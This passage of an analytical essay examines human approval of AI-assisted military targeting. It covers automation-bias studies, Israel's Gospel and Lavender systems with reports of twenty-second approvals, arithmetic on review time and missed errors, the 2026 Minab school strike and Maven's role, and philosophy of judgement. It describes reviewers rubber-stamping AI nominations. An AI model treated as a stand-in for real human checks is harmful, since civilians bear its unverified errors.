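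Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easy it makes the answer to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which surveys this research, notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For the truck by the barn, a statement that the object "matches launcher features" gives the officer nothing to check. A link to the three seconds of video in which the tubes are clearest would let the officer check the answer, as would a frame that shows men unloading pipe. The medical evidence fits this, since people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

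General knowledge of AI protects people from bad advice less than one might expect. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI switched more often than people with almost none, so a short course could make soldiers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who played the part of a language model in training scored higher on AI literacy afterwards than 133 in a control group. But trust in AI apparently fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both had heard about AI's limitations. A general fall in trust makes people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

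The warning to the Australian cadets had the same drawback, since they learned from it that labels could be wrong but not when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a particular system performs. For a targeting officer, that might mean knowing that the software confuses pipe racks with launchers in low sun but rarely at noon. Practice with errors planted by instructors could teach this, and would also give people a reason to keep looking when the machine is nearly always right. None of these military experiments tested such training.

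There is better evidence for asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Everyone in the aircraft test answered before hearing from the adviser, so the low rates of automation bias there may understate how often people follow a label that is on the screen from the start. That was the case for the radiologists and usually is for an officer reviewing target nominations.

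The drawback is that an officer who has to assess a truck before seeing the label saves none of the time the label was meant to save. A force could reserve this method for targets near houses, or hide the label on a random sample of other targets and compare the officer's answers with the machine's.

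## What does human approval amount to when targets arrive by the hundred?

People in the experiments judged only a few pictures, but a targeting officer who finishes with one truck gets the next. The officer's approval can mean several things. It is a check if the officer had a real chance of finding a mistake. It is an authorisation if the officer has the power to commit the force to the attack and must answer for it. It is a formality if the officer would have said yes whatever the truck was carrying. A general who signs a list that trusted staff have examined authorises the attacks without checking them, which is reasonable as long as the staff checked them properly.

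Most of what the public knows about how people approve targets in large numbers comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023.

### What the Gospel and Lavender produce

Two tools used by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, have drawn most of the attention. According to reporting summarised by Sylvia (2025), the Gospel helps create profiles of fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender does the same for people.

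The Gospel compares intercepted calls, satellite images and other data, and produces the coordinates of suspected targets such as tunnels and rockets. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer told The Washington Post that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst then vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's list of what it may attack.

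Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that staff used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. The figure of 50 can't cover every kind of target, since Israel struck more than 5,000 in its 2014 campaign. The IDF's count of strikes is a better guide to volume. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reports that the IDF counted 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day.

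Lavender starts from data about known militants. It learns what they have in common, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with another militant, then looks for those features in other people. Almost every person in Gaza reportedly gets a score from 1 to 100 that predicts how likely they are to be a militant. Someone then has to judge how high the score must be before a person becomes a possible target. An Israeli intelligence commander described this step in a 2023 lecture: "We rank the results and determine the threshold."

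### Twenty seconds

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these tools during the war. They said that about two weeks in, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names and found that 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas, after which the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

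For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only remaining identity check was for a person to listen and make sure that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target," said a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. He did dozens a day and felt he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". An estimate of the number of civilians nearby came afterwards.

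This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but approving the identity of any man on the list was a formality. The check could not detect that a man was using a militant's old phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way, after a militant passed his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

B. said officers shortened the check because Lavender seemed to be right most of the time, and another officer told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. Lack of time doesn't fully explain the short checks. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, so B. could probably have spent longer on each, even with other duties.

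If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no real link to Hamas. But the figure came from an early sample, and B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 people score above 80 and 90 per cent of them are militants. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds another 10,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants. The list's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent, and the number of people wrongly on it rises from 2,000 to 6,000. B. also said that a looser definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers.

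### The Israeli military's denial

In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) rejects this account. It says that an analyst must independently examine any suggestion from the software, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians in that particular attack. It describes Lavender as a database and says that a person's presence in it is never enough by itself.

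Much of the denial is compatible with what the officers said, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. But the IDF also told *The Guardian* that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, or with the three people who told *The Washington Post* that Lavender scores how likely someone is to be a militant.

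### What later reporting changed

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They cite the Post's December 2024 investigation, which only partly supports them. It found that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, and that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. But it also found that the IDF had cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any, and that at times the only requirement was that the target be male.

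*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that units differed in how they confirmed that someone was a militant. Some officers did so only after overhearing the person talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

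The twenty-second check was therefore not the rule everywhere, but several people in separate investigations describe approvals that were about as thin.

Kahn and colleagues' argument about the thresholds has better support. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even when the target was a fighter of the lowest rank. In earlier wars with Hamas, the limit was often zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. Under the new limit, an analyst could spend five hours correctly identifying a target and still send forward a strike that was allowed to kill up to 20 civilians. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the fault lay in human rules rather than in malfunctioning machines.

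But the rules and the software are hard to separate. Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and officers told Abraham that the army turned to automation because it could not investigate tens of thousands of them by hand. Without a tool of this kind, the order to pursue them all would have been much harder to carry out.

Reviewers also worked from poor estimates of how many people were in a building. Israeli intelligence divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each one. If activity in a sector fell to a quarter of its pre-war level, officers would assume that a block with 40 residents now held ten. Under a limit of 20, they could approve the strike. But phones run out of power, small children don't carry them, and families under bombardment crowd together, so the block might hold 60. Spending longer on the same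 estimate would not have revealed the error, but drone footage might have, and Israeli air force analysts asked colleagues to use more of it.

### What remains unknown

Omand also pointed out that the Israeli military had given no outsider independent access to its systems. Nobody outside the military knows how many strikes began with a nomination from the Gospel or Lavender, how many nominations reviewers rejected, or how many targets got three minutes of review and how many got five hours. Nor do they know how many people died because of mistaken identity. The IDF may not know that number either, since officers told Kingsley that reviews after a strike rarely tried to count the civilians killed.

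It is also unclear whether people working without software would have chosen better under the same orders. B., who had lost people himself, said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger distort judgement, but there is no public evidence comparing Lavender's errors with those of Israeli analysts assessing the same people without it.

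### Minutes per target

The time available to review each target is easy to calculate:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets

The American campaign against Iran averaged about 342 targets a day. The number of people reviewing them is not public, but if there were twenty, each working a twelve-hour day, they would have 14,400 minutes in total, or 42 minutes per target. On a day with 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes per target.

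The real figure could be much higher than 42 minutes, since staff review many targets before a war starts. It could also be lower, because the 342 targets include only those that forces struck. If reviewers rejected one nomination for every one they approved, the figure would fall to 21 minutes. If two people also had to examine each nomination separately, it would fall to between ten and eleven.

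The same calculation shows roughly how much checking was possible in Gaza. Twenty minutes for each of Lavender's 37,000 names comes to about 12,300 hours. Three hundred soldiers working eight-hour shifts on nothing else could have finished in just over five days. At five hours a name, they would have needed 77 days. The soldiers had plenty of other work, so the checks would have taken longer than this, but a force of that size could still have spent far more than twenty seconds on each name. Commanders wanted more strikes, and longer checks would have meant fewer in the first weeks.

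### Errors that get through

Time matters because it affects how many mistakes reviewers catch. If *N* is the number of nominations, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, then

missed errors = N × e × (1 − c)

If 5 per cent of 1,000 target nominations are wrong, there are 50 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of them stop 40 and approve the other ten.

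Those reviewers are doing well, but the force still attacks ten wrong targets. Suppose instead that they catch 80 per cent of errors when they have 42 minutes for each target but only half when they have 14. They would miss between three and four errors on a day with 342 nominations and 25 on a day with 1,000. Wrong attacks would rise about sevenfold when nominations roughly tripled.

More accurate software lowers *e*, which means fewer mistakes on a list of fixed length, but a longer list can cancel the gain. A staff that nominates 100 targets by hand and gets 10 per cent wrong makes ten mistakes. Software that gets only 2 per cent wrong but nominates 2,000 makes 40. Both sides of the argument over accuracy can then cite a true figure, because the error rate has fallen while the number of people attacked by mistake has risen.

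The catch rate also depends on what reviewers can see. If the software and the reviewer both rely on an outdated map, as staff may have done before the strike on the school in Minab, *c* for that kind of error is close to zero however long the reviewer takes. Commanders can also lack information they need. Reports to senior Israeli officers did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, a former official told the Post, so a general could not tell which targets needed closer review.

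### What overloaded reviewers do

Hill and Gerras (2026), professors at the US Army War College, compare the reviewer's position to that of two women in an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. The women start eating the chocolates and stuffing them into their clothes, and the supervisor, who sees no unwrapped chocolates, orders the belt to go faster.

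Hill and Gerras argue that officers who fall behind can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help is scarce when everyone is overloaded, and military culture discourages giving up, so they improvise. They may bundle decisions, approving 50 nominations as one package whose contents they no longer know. They may defer to the AI, accepting its recommendations without the scrutiny that procedure requires. Or they may change the system's settings without permission, for instance by hiding detail or letting the software handle more cases alone. When the backlog clears, their superiors conclude that the process works.

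The argument is a forecast, and its only direct evidence from war is two quotations from officers who spoke to Abraham. But other accounts from Gaza fit it. One officer told Abraham that, on his own initiative, he had added about 1,200 people at once to a system that tracked when targets were at home. Officers also described a fixed limit on civilian deaths for every junior militant, which the IDF denies. Such a limit would also bundle decisions, because it would settle in advance a question that the law requires to be answered for each attack.

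The comparison with the conveyor belt fails in one respect, because the officers were struggling to meet a demand for more targets. The officer added those 1,200 people because the number of attacks had fallen, and B.'s colleagues lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran short of targets. Commanders shouted at them to "bring us more targets". Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number each day. Extra reviewers would not have relieved that pressure, and might have approved more targets.

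Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval will not survive high-intensity war, and that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than an overloaded officer. They could be right when seconds decide the outcome, but a suspected militant asleep at home is seldom so urgent a target. A force that can't review 1,000 such targets in a day can attack fewer of them.

### Could faster tools free time?

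The IDF argues that its tools organise information so that people can "focus on assessment, verification, and decision-making". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate by giving them more complete information about a target. Software that saves 30 minutes of searching on each of 100 targets would also free 50 hours that analysts could spend on review.

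For that to happen, the number of targets has to stay roughly the same, and in Gaza it did not. A soldier in the IDF's targeting division told +972 Magazine that there was no time to look deeply into a target and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

The freed time also has to go to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. On a day with 1,000 nominations, the twenty reviewers have 14,400 minutes between them. If 900 of the targets are launchers and radars in open country and get five minutes each, the 100 near houses can get 99 minutes each. The sorting has to be right, because a house that the software misclassifies as an empty barn gets five minutes. Israel also sorted targets, but mainly by military value. It investigated senior commanders at length and spent less time on junior militants, whom it often attacked at home among their families.

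Reviewers need evidence from outside the software, and they need to be able to reject a target without falling behind a quota. The force also has to find out how often their decisions are right. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become "a mere formality", but a low rejection rate alone would not show whether it had. If 5 per cent of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors, they will reject only 4 per cent of nominations for that reason, which from outside may look like rubber-stamping.

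A force could test whether human approval catches mistakes by slipping 50 realistic target nominations, all known to be wrong, into the queue. Stopping 40 would show that the reviewers' approval is a working check, while stopping only two would show that it is close to a formality, even if they spent an hour on each nomination. The force would have to remove the planted nominations before any aircraft flew.

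## Why was a school in Minab struck?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a working day in Iran. News of attacks elsewhere had reached the school that morning, and teachers were phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. American target records still described the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which serves alongside Iran's regular military.

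Reported death tolls range from 156 to 175 or more. In March the Iranian authorities put the toll at 168, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), and a partial list from the judiciary's news agency included 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave 175 or more. In September a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. The later figures are probably more accurate, because Iranian forensic teams kept identifying remains for months.

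### The label that nobody changed

The school building once belonged to the military. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside an IRGC naval compound. By October 2016 a wall separated it from the rest of the compound, and pupils could enter from the street without passing a guard. Images from 2017 show a football pitch. Human Rights Watch (2026) places the school on the compound's border, so an old map would show the school and the compound as a single site.

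In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The analyst's note never reached commanders. The official database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody changed its database entry.

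The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrances and the football pitch were already visible. The age of the images alone would therefore not explain the mistake. To catch it, someone also had to check whether the site's label was still correct, and a reviewer who expects a naval base may take a football pitch for a parade ground.

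The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, supplied the old label to US Central Command. According to Just Security, officers there reportedly used this record to work out the strike's coordinates without checking it against current images. They could also have asked for vetting, a separate check on the intelligence behind a target. American doctrine makes vetting optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

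Doctrine also requires a commander to decide whether to strike. After that decision, there was little chance to stop. The research group Forensic Architecture counted nine strikes on the area within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit. But the group argues that American forces had time to recognise their mistake before later strikes, because news that the school was hit had come out by then.

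### How the explanation changed

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March The New York Times reported that American investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible and traced the error to outdated targeting data. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former officials and others who blamed the people who build target lists. They thought AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search might have turned up the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

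In September Bloomberg published a longer list of causes, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, the inquiry found compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, as well as outdated intelligence and a wrong classification. The officials said Trump had asked for an overwhelming assault only days before it began, which left less time to compile targets. They also said civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

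Those specialists might have caught the error because they look for civilians at a site, while targeting staff look for its military features. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for mapping the presence of civilians before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists such advisory teams and the use of several intelligence sources among the safeguards that American forces had added in recent years.

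The September account adds causes to the March one without contradicting it. But the people who described the inquiry were anonymous, and the blame they assign affects their own institutions. The old entry reflects badly on the Defense Intelligence Agency, a rushed list on Central Command and the White House, and misplaced trust in software on the Maven office and Palantir.

The inquiry's report could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released it. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). By July, leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a review of the intelligence. Egypt Independent reported that, according to lawmakers, a general from outside Central Command had submitted a first version of the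 report in April and the command had held it since. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The official position that month was that the investigation would take "as long as necessary", ProPublica reported.

In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings had still not been released. The military has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

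### What the UN mission concluded

On 17 September, Lotz (2026) reported in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the UN mission had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission rejected the possibility that the missiles had been meant for the military site next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises this as a finding that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building".

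That phrase can mean that the Americans aimed at the building, or that they knew it was a school. The mission's reasoning supports the first meaning, since the mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and had been reckless about that risk. A missile aimed accurately at a mislabelled building would land where these did, so the finding is compatible with a data error. Whether officers were aware of the risk depends on what they saw. According to press reports, someone ignored warnings about the target information, and Pentagon records should show who received them.

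### Did Maven recommend the school?

Albergotti's sources described the compound as a deliberate target, probably from a list that Central Command had built over decades and that military lawyers could examine. They said the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and the compound was neither. People would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

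According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources attributed a larger role to Maven. They said that military records still labelled the school an IRGC facility, that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. The Pentagon says Maven does not select targets on its own.

All of this could be true, because software can recommend a target it didn't discover. Maven may have taken an old entry from the database and placed it on a new list. In that case, analysts made the original error years earlier, and the software made the entry look newly important. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on this point because they took part in the internal review, while much of Albergotti's account infers what staff did here from what they usually do.

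There is less evidence about Claude. The Decoder writes that the model, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account connects Claude to the file on this school. If Claude did summarise that file, it could have repeated the words "IRGC facility", but it could not have mentioned the 2019 note unless someone had given it access to the tool that held the note.

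### Would it have happened without AI?

A correct entry in the database would almost certainly have prevented the strike on the school, because staff remove known schools from target lists. It is harder to say whether the school would still have been struck with the wrong entry but without Maven.

Armed forces made such mistakes long before Maven. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA was trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency but picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not show that the embassy had moved there three years earlier. Lawfare, which attributes the problem to the Pentagon rather than to AI, cites the 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians whom Americans had misidentified. Several reviews over the years left the Minab entry uncorrected, and it seems unlikely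 that all of them were rushed.

Defense One cites the strike to argue that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. Reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes support this. But nobody had to check this building quickly just because the tool was fast. Unlike a rocket launcher, the school could not be moved. Commanders who wanted to surprise Iran could have struck the urgent targets first and left doubtful buildings for the next day.

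Maven could also have contributed by making the target list longer. The first day's strikes hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, according to O'Connor. Suppose the force could have struck only 100 without Maven, and the site ranked 600th (both figures are invented). The force would not have struck the site, even if its reviewers were no more careful. Forensic Architecture thought the compound's work was probably administrative, which might suggest a low rank. But the compound belonged to the IRGC's navy and lay near the Strait of Hormuz, so planners may have ranked it high.

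The causes can also reinforce each other. If three checks catch shares c₁, c₂ and c₃ of wrong entries, and their misses are independent, the chance that a wrong entry gets through is

(1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃)

Suppose that routine reviews catch 20 per cent of wrong entries, vetting before the strike catches 50 per cent and civilian-harm specialists catch 70 per cent. If these checks are independent, the chance that a wrong entry passes all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. Without the specialists, the chance rises to 40 per cent. If haste also halves the share that vetting catches, it rises to 60 per cent. These figures are invented, and real checks are rarely independent because reviewers often rely on the same record.

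In this example, bad data starts the error, while staff cuts and haste make it five times as likely to lead to a strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify an intelligence failure it did not create. This is also the most plausible reading of Minab, though some parts of it are better supported than others. Several accounts agree that the entry was outdated. The claim that haste and trust in Maven removed a check that would otherwise have worked rests mainly on anonymous officials cited by Bloomberg. The missing specialists are a separate matter, because people chose to cut those posts and slower software would not have restored them.

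### Evidence that could decide it

Central Command should already have most of the relevant records.

| Evidence | Would suggest a data failure alone | Would suggest that speed or AI mattered |
|---|---|---|
| When the site joined the attack plan | Long before planners used Maven | In late February, from a Maven list |
| Its rank on the list | High enough for a much shorter list | Too low for a slower force to reach |
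| Vetting | Took place and missed the school | Staff skipped or shortened it to save time |
| Warnings about old data | Never reached the reviewers | Appeared on screen, and reviewers moved on |
| Other first-day targets | As many errors as in slower campaigns | More errors, especially among late additions |

No single row would be conclusive. For example, staff might have skipped vetting because the people who did it had lost their jobs, rather than because time was short.

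An experiment could help settle what the records can't. Investigators could give the original file, mixed in with others, to analysts who had never heard of Minab. Half would see that Maven had recommended the site, and within each half some would have ten minutes and others three hours. If nearly everyone approved the strike, the file was the problem. If the analysts with three hours usually found the school, time mattered, and if those who saw the recommendation missed the school more often, trust in Maven mattered too.

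### Checking targets with more AI

Central Command has responded partly by having software do more of the checking. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command also draws on more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Cooper told his forces in a memo of 26 May, seen by Breaking Defense (2026), that protecting civilians applied to "every target nomination" and every strike.

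These changes address the failure at Minab more directly than extra review time would, because they give reviewers evidence from outside the old record. They also seem practical. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have the wrong label, and the software flags nine of those and 99 of the other 990. Reviewers would have 108 flags to examine. At 20 minutes each, this would take 36 hours in total, or less than two hours for each of 20 reviewers.

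But the tenth wrong target would have no flag, and reviewers might therefore assume its label was right. To guard against this error of omission, staff could also check a random sample of unflagged targets.

There is little evidence yet on whether AI makes strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no sign that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, but those experiments are weak evidence about a tool designed to spot schools. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He also said the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Central Command could begin checking with the intelligence review that its leaders had not ordered by July.

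The upgraded Maven still can't correct the official database. If it flags a school that the database lists as a barracks, an analyst can take the building off that day's target list, but it stays in the database as a barracks until somebody changes the entry.

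## What can human judgement do that calculation cannot?

The updated Maven can help analysts estimate whether a building is a school or a barracks, but it can't settle how sure a commander should be before bombing it. People usually say that deciding that takes judgement. Philosophers and soldiers have used the word to mean several things, and machines can approximate some of these better than others.

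### Judging without a rule

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as the ability to deliberate well about how to act. People deliberate about things that could turn out otherwise, so they can't proceed as they would in a proof. They also need to know the particulars of a situation, which takes experience, so Aristotle thought a young person could be a fine mathematician but not practically wise. He distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which finds effective means to any goal, good or bad. Cleverness is enough to rank aircraft by how soon they can strike a target, but seeing that the target isn't worth striking takes practical wisdom.

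Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that writing more rules doesn't remove the need for judgement. To apply a rule, a person has to recognise that a case falls under it. A second rule could specify how to recognise such cases, but applying that one would take a third, and so on. At some point somebody has to see that a rule fits without relying on another rule. Kant thought people could sharpen this ability through examples and practice but could not learn it from instructions. His argument is a bigger problem for software that follows written rules than for machine learning, because a trained model also learns from examples.

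Kant's later *Critique of the Power of Judgment* distinguishes two kinds of judgement. In determining judgement, a person already has a rule or concept and applies it to the case, as an analyst does when matching a building to an entry on the no-strike list. In reflecting judgement, the person has only the case and must find a concept for it. Kant was writing about beauty and nature, but soldiers also face cases for which they have no ready concept.

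In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French recounts a case from Somalia in 1992. Colonel Michael Campbell, an American Marine, had orders to destroy three tanks at the edge of a poor community. As his unit approached, the turrets turned towards it, and his subordinates urged him to fire first. The tanks seemed to meet every condition of a sensible rule on self-defence, but Campbell held fire. The hatches opened and children climbed out. The enemy had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them.

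Campbell had probably never been taught a rule that covered tanks being used as a playground. But according to the account, he may have noticed something slightly wrong in how the turrets moved. If so, part of what looks like wisdom was an unconscious prediction, and a machine with enough examples of turret movements might make the same prediction. If soldiers had been inside the tanks, his own men could have died because he hesitated.

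Hannah Arendt applied Kant's idea to politics. In her essay "Truth and Politics" and her lectures on Kant, she describes judging as thinking from the standpoints of people who are absent. She meant asking how the matter would look from where they stand, not sharing their feelings or counting their votes, and she thought a judgement improved as it took in more of these positions. An officer who judged the truck by the barn in this way would consider the family in the farmhouse, the crews on the airfield and the neighbours who will live beside the crater. But Arendt thought that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, was almost unable to see anything from another person's point of view. Having a human in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee judgement in her sense.

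Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used the word friction for the countless small things, such as fog, exhaustion and late messages, that make simple tasks hard in war. Because of friction, a commander never has the full picture and needs what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to quickly grasp a truth that most minds would miss or reach only after long study. He also needs the resolve to act on that truth.

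Much of this quick grasp is prediction, such as judging whether the enemy is massing behind a hill, and in some settings a machine may predict better. Clausewitz's commander has an advantage mainly where the data are poor or the enemy is trying to mislead. Practical wisdom and Arendt's kind of judgement are harder to delegate to a machine, because they concern what is worth doing, and more facts about the enemy's position don't settle that.

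### Cheap prediction and the same 90 per cent

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2020) build an economic argument on this difference. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning similarly makes judgement more valuable by making prediction easier. They define judgement narrowly, as "the specification of payoffs", which means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. A force that makes more predictions has more occasions to make these judgements.

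Suppose software gives a probability *p* that a building is in military use. Destroying it brings a gain *B* if the software is right and does harm *H* if the building is civilian. Counting only these, a strike is favoured when

pB > (1 − p)H

At p = 0.9, this becomes 0.9B > 0.1H, so the harm has to be less than nine times the gain. Two commanders who agree on all the facts and read the prediction correctly can still make opposite decisions. Suppose both put the gain at 10. One puts the harm at 50, compares 9 with 5, and strikes. The other gives more weight to the lives of foreign civilians, puts the harm at 200, compares 9 with 20, and holds fire.

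Better prediction can still bring the two commanders to the same decision. Rearranging the formula shows that each should strike when *p* is above H ÷ (B + H), which is about 83 per cent for the first commander and 95 per cent for the second. If new evidence raises the estimate to 97 per cent, both will strike, and if it lowers the estimate to 70 per cent, neither will. They still disagree about what the lives are worth, but the disagreement no longer affects what they do about this building. If the harm would be a thousand times the gain, as someone might say of a full school, the estimate has to exceed 99.9 per cent.

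The formula leaves out the option of taking another look and the people next door who would die even if the building were military. It also puts gain and harm on one scale, though some people would deny that any military gain can be weighed against the loss of a classroom. The choice isn't a simple trade in law either, because states that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not in military use. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the formula is the right way to decide.

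Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by how good the data are and how hard the judgement is, and they don't expect people to keep all of them.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

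They think most military operations involve poor data and hard judgements, so junior soldiers will need more judgement. A clever enemy will also try to change the problem the software was built to solve, or attack the people making the judgements, for example with disinformation.

Goldfarb and Lindsay show that judgement becomes more valuable, but not that armed forces will exercise more of it. In Gaza, nominating targets became easy and, by several officers' accounts, some units thought less about each one. Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning helps explain this. If a commander can state in advance what to do in each kind of case, one judgement can cover thousands of cases, and power moves to the top. The Israeli high command's decision to let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike worked in much this way.

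### Where the values get in

The US Air Force officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) would make such advance decisions explicit. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, they break a choice into four steps: listing the alternatives, defining the possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each result is worth. They would give the first three steps mostly to machines and keep the fourth for people.

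In one example, a commander gives 1,000 points to the destruction of an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to the loss of a fighter jet. Destroying two carriers and losing two jets scores 1,000, the same as destroying one carrier and losing none. A commander who strongly prefers one of these results should change the points. The commander can set the points before the battle, so a machine can act on them at once.

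Setting points has an advantage over leaving the values in an officer's head, because other people can read the points, argue about them and trace a bad decision to them. But suppose the commander sets the points on Monday and the enemy offers a ceasefire on Tuesday. Sinking the carrier still scores 1,000, though it might now prolong the war. Somebody has to notice that the points no longer fit the case, which is the problem Kant described.

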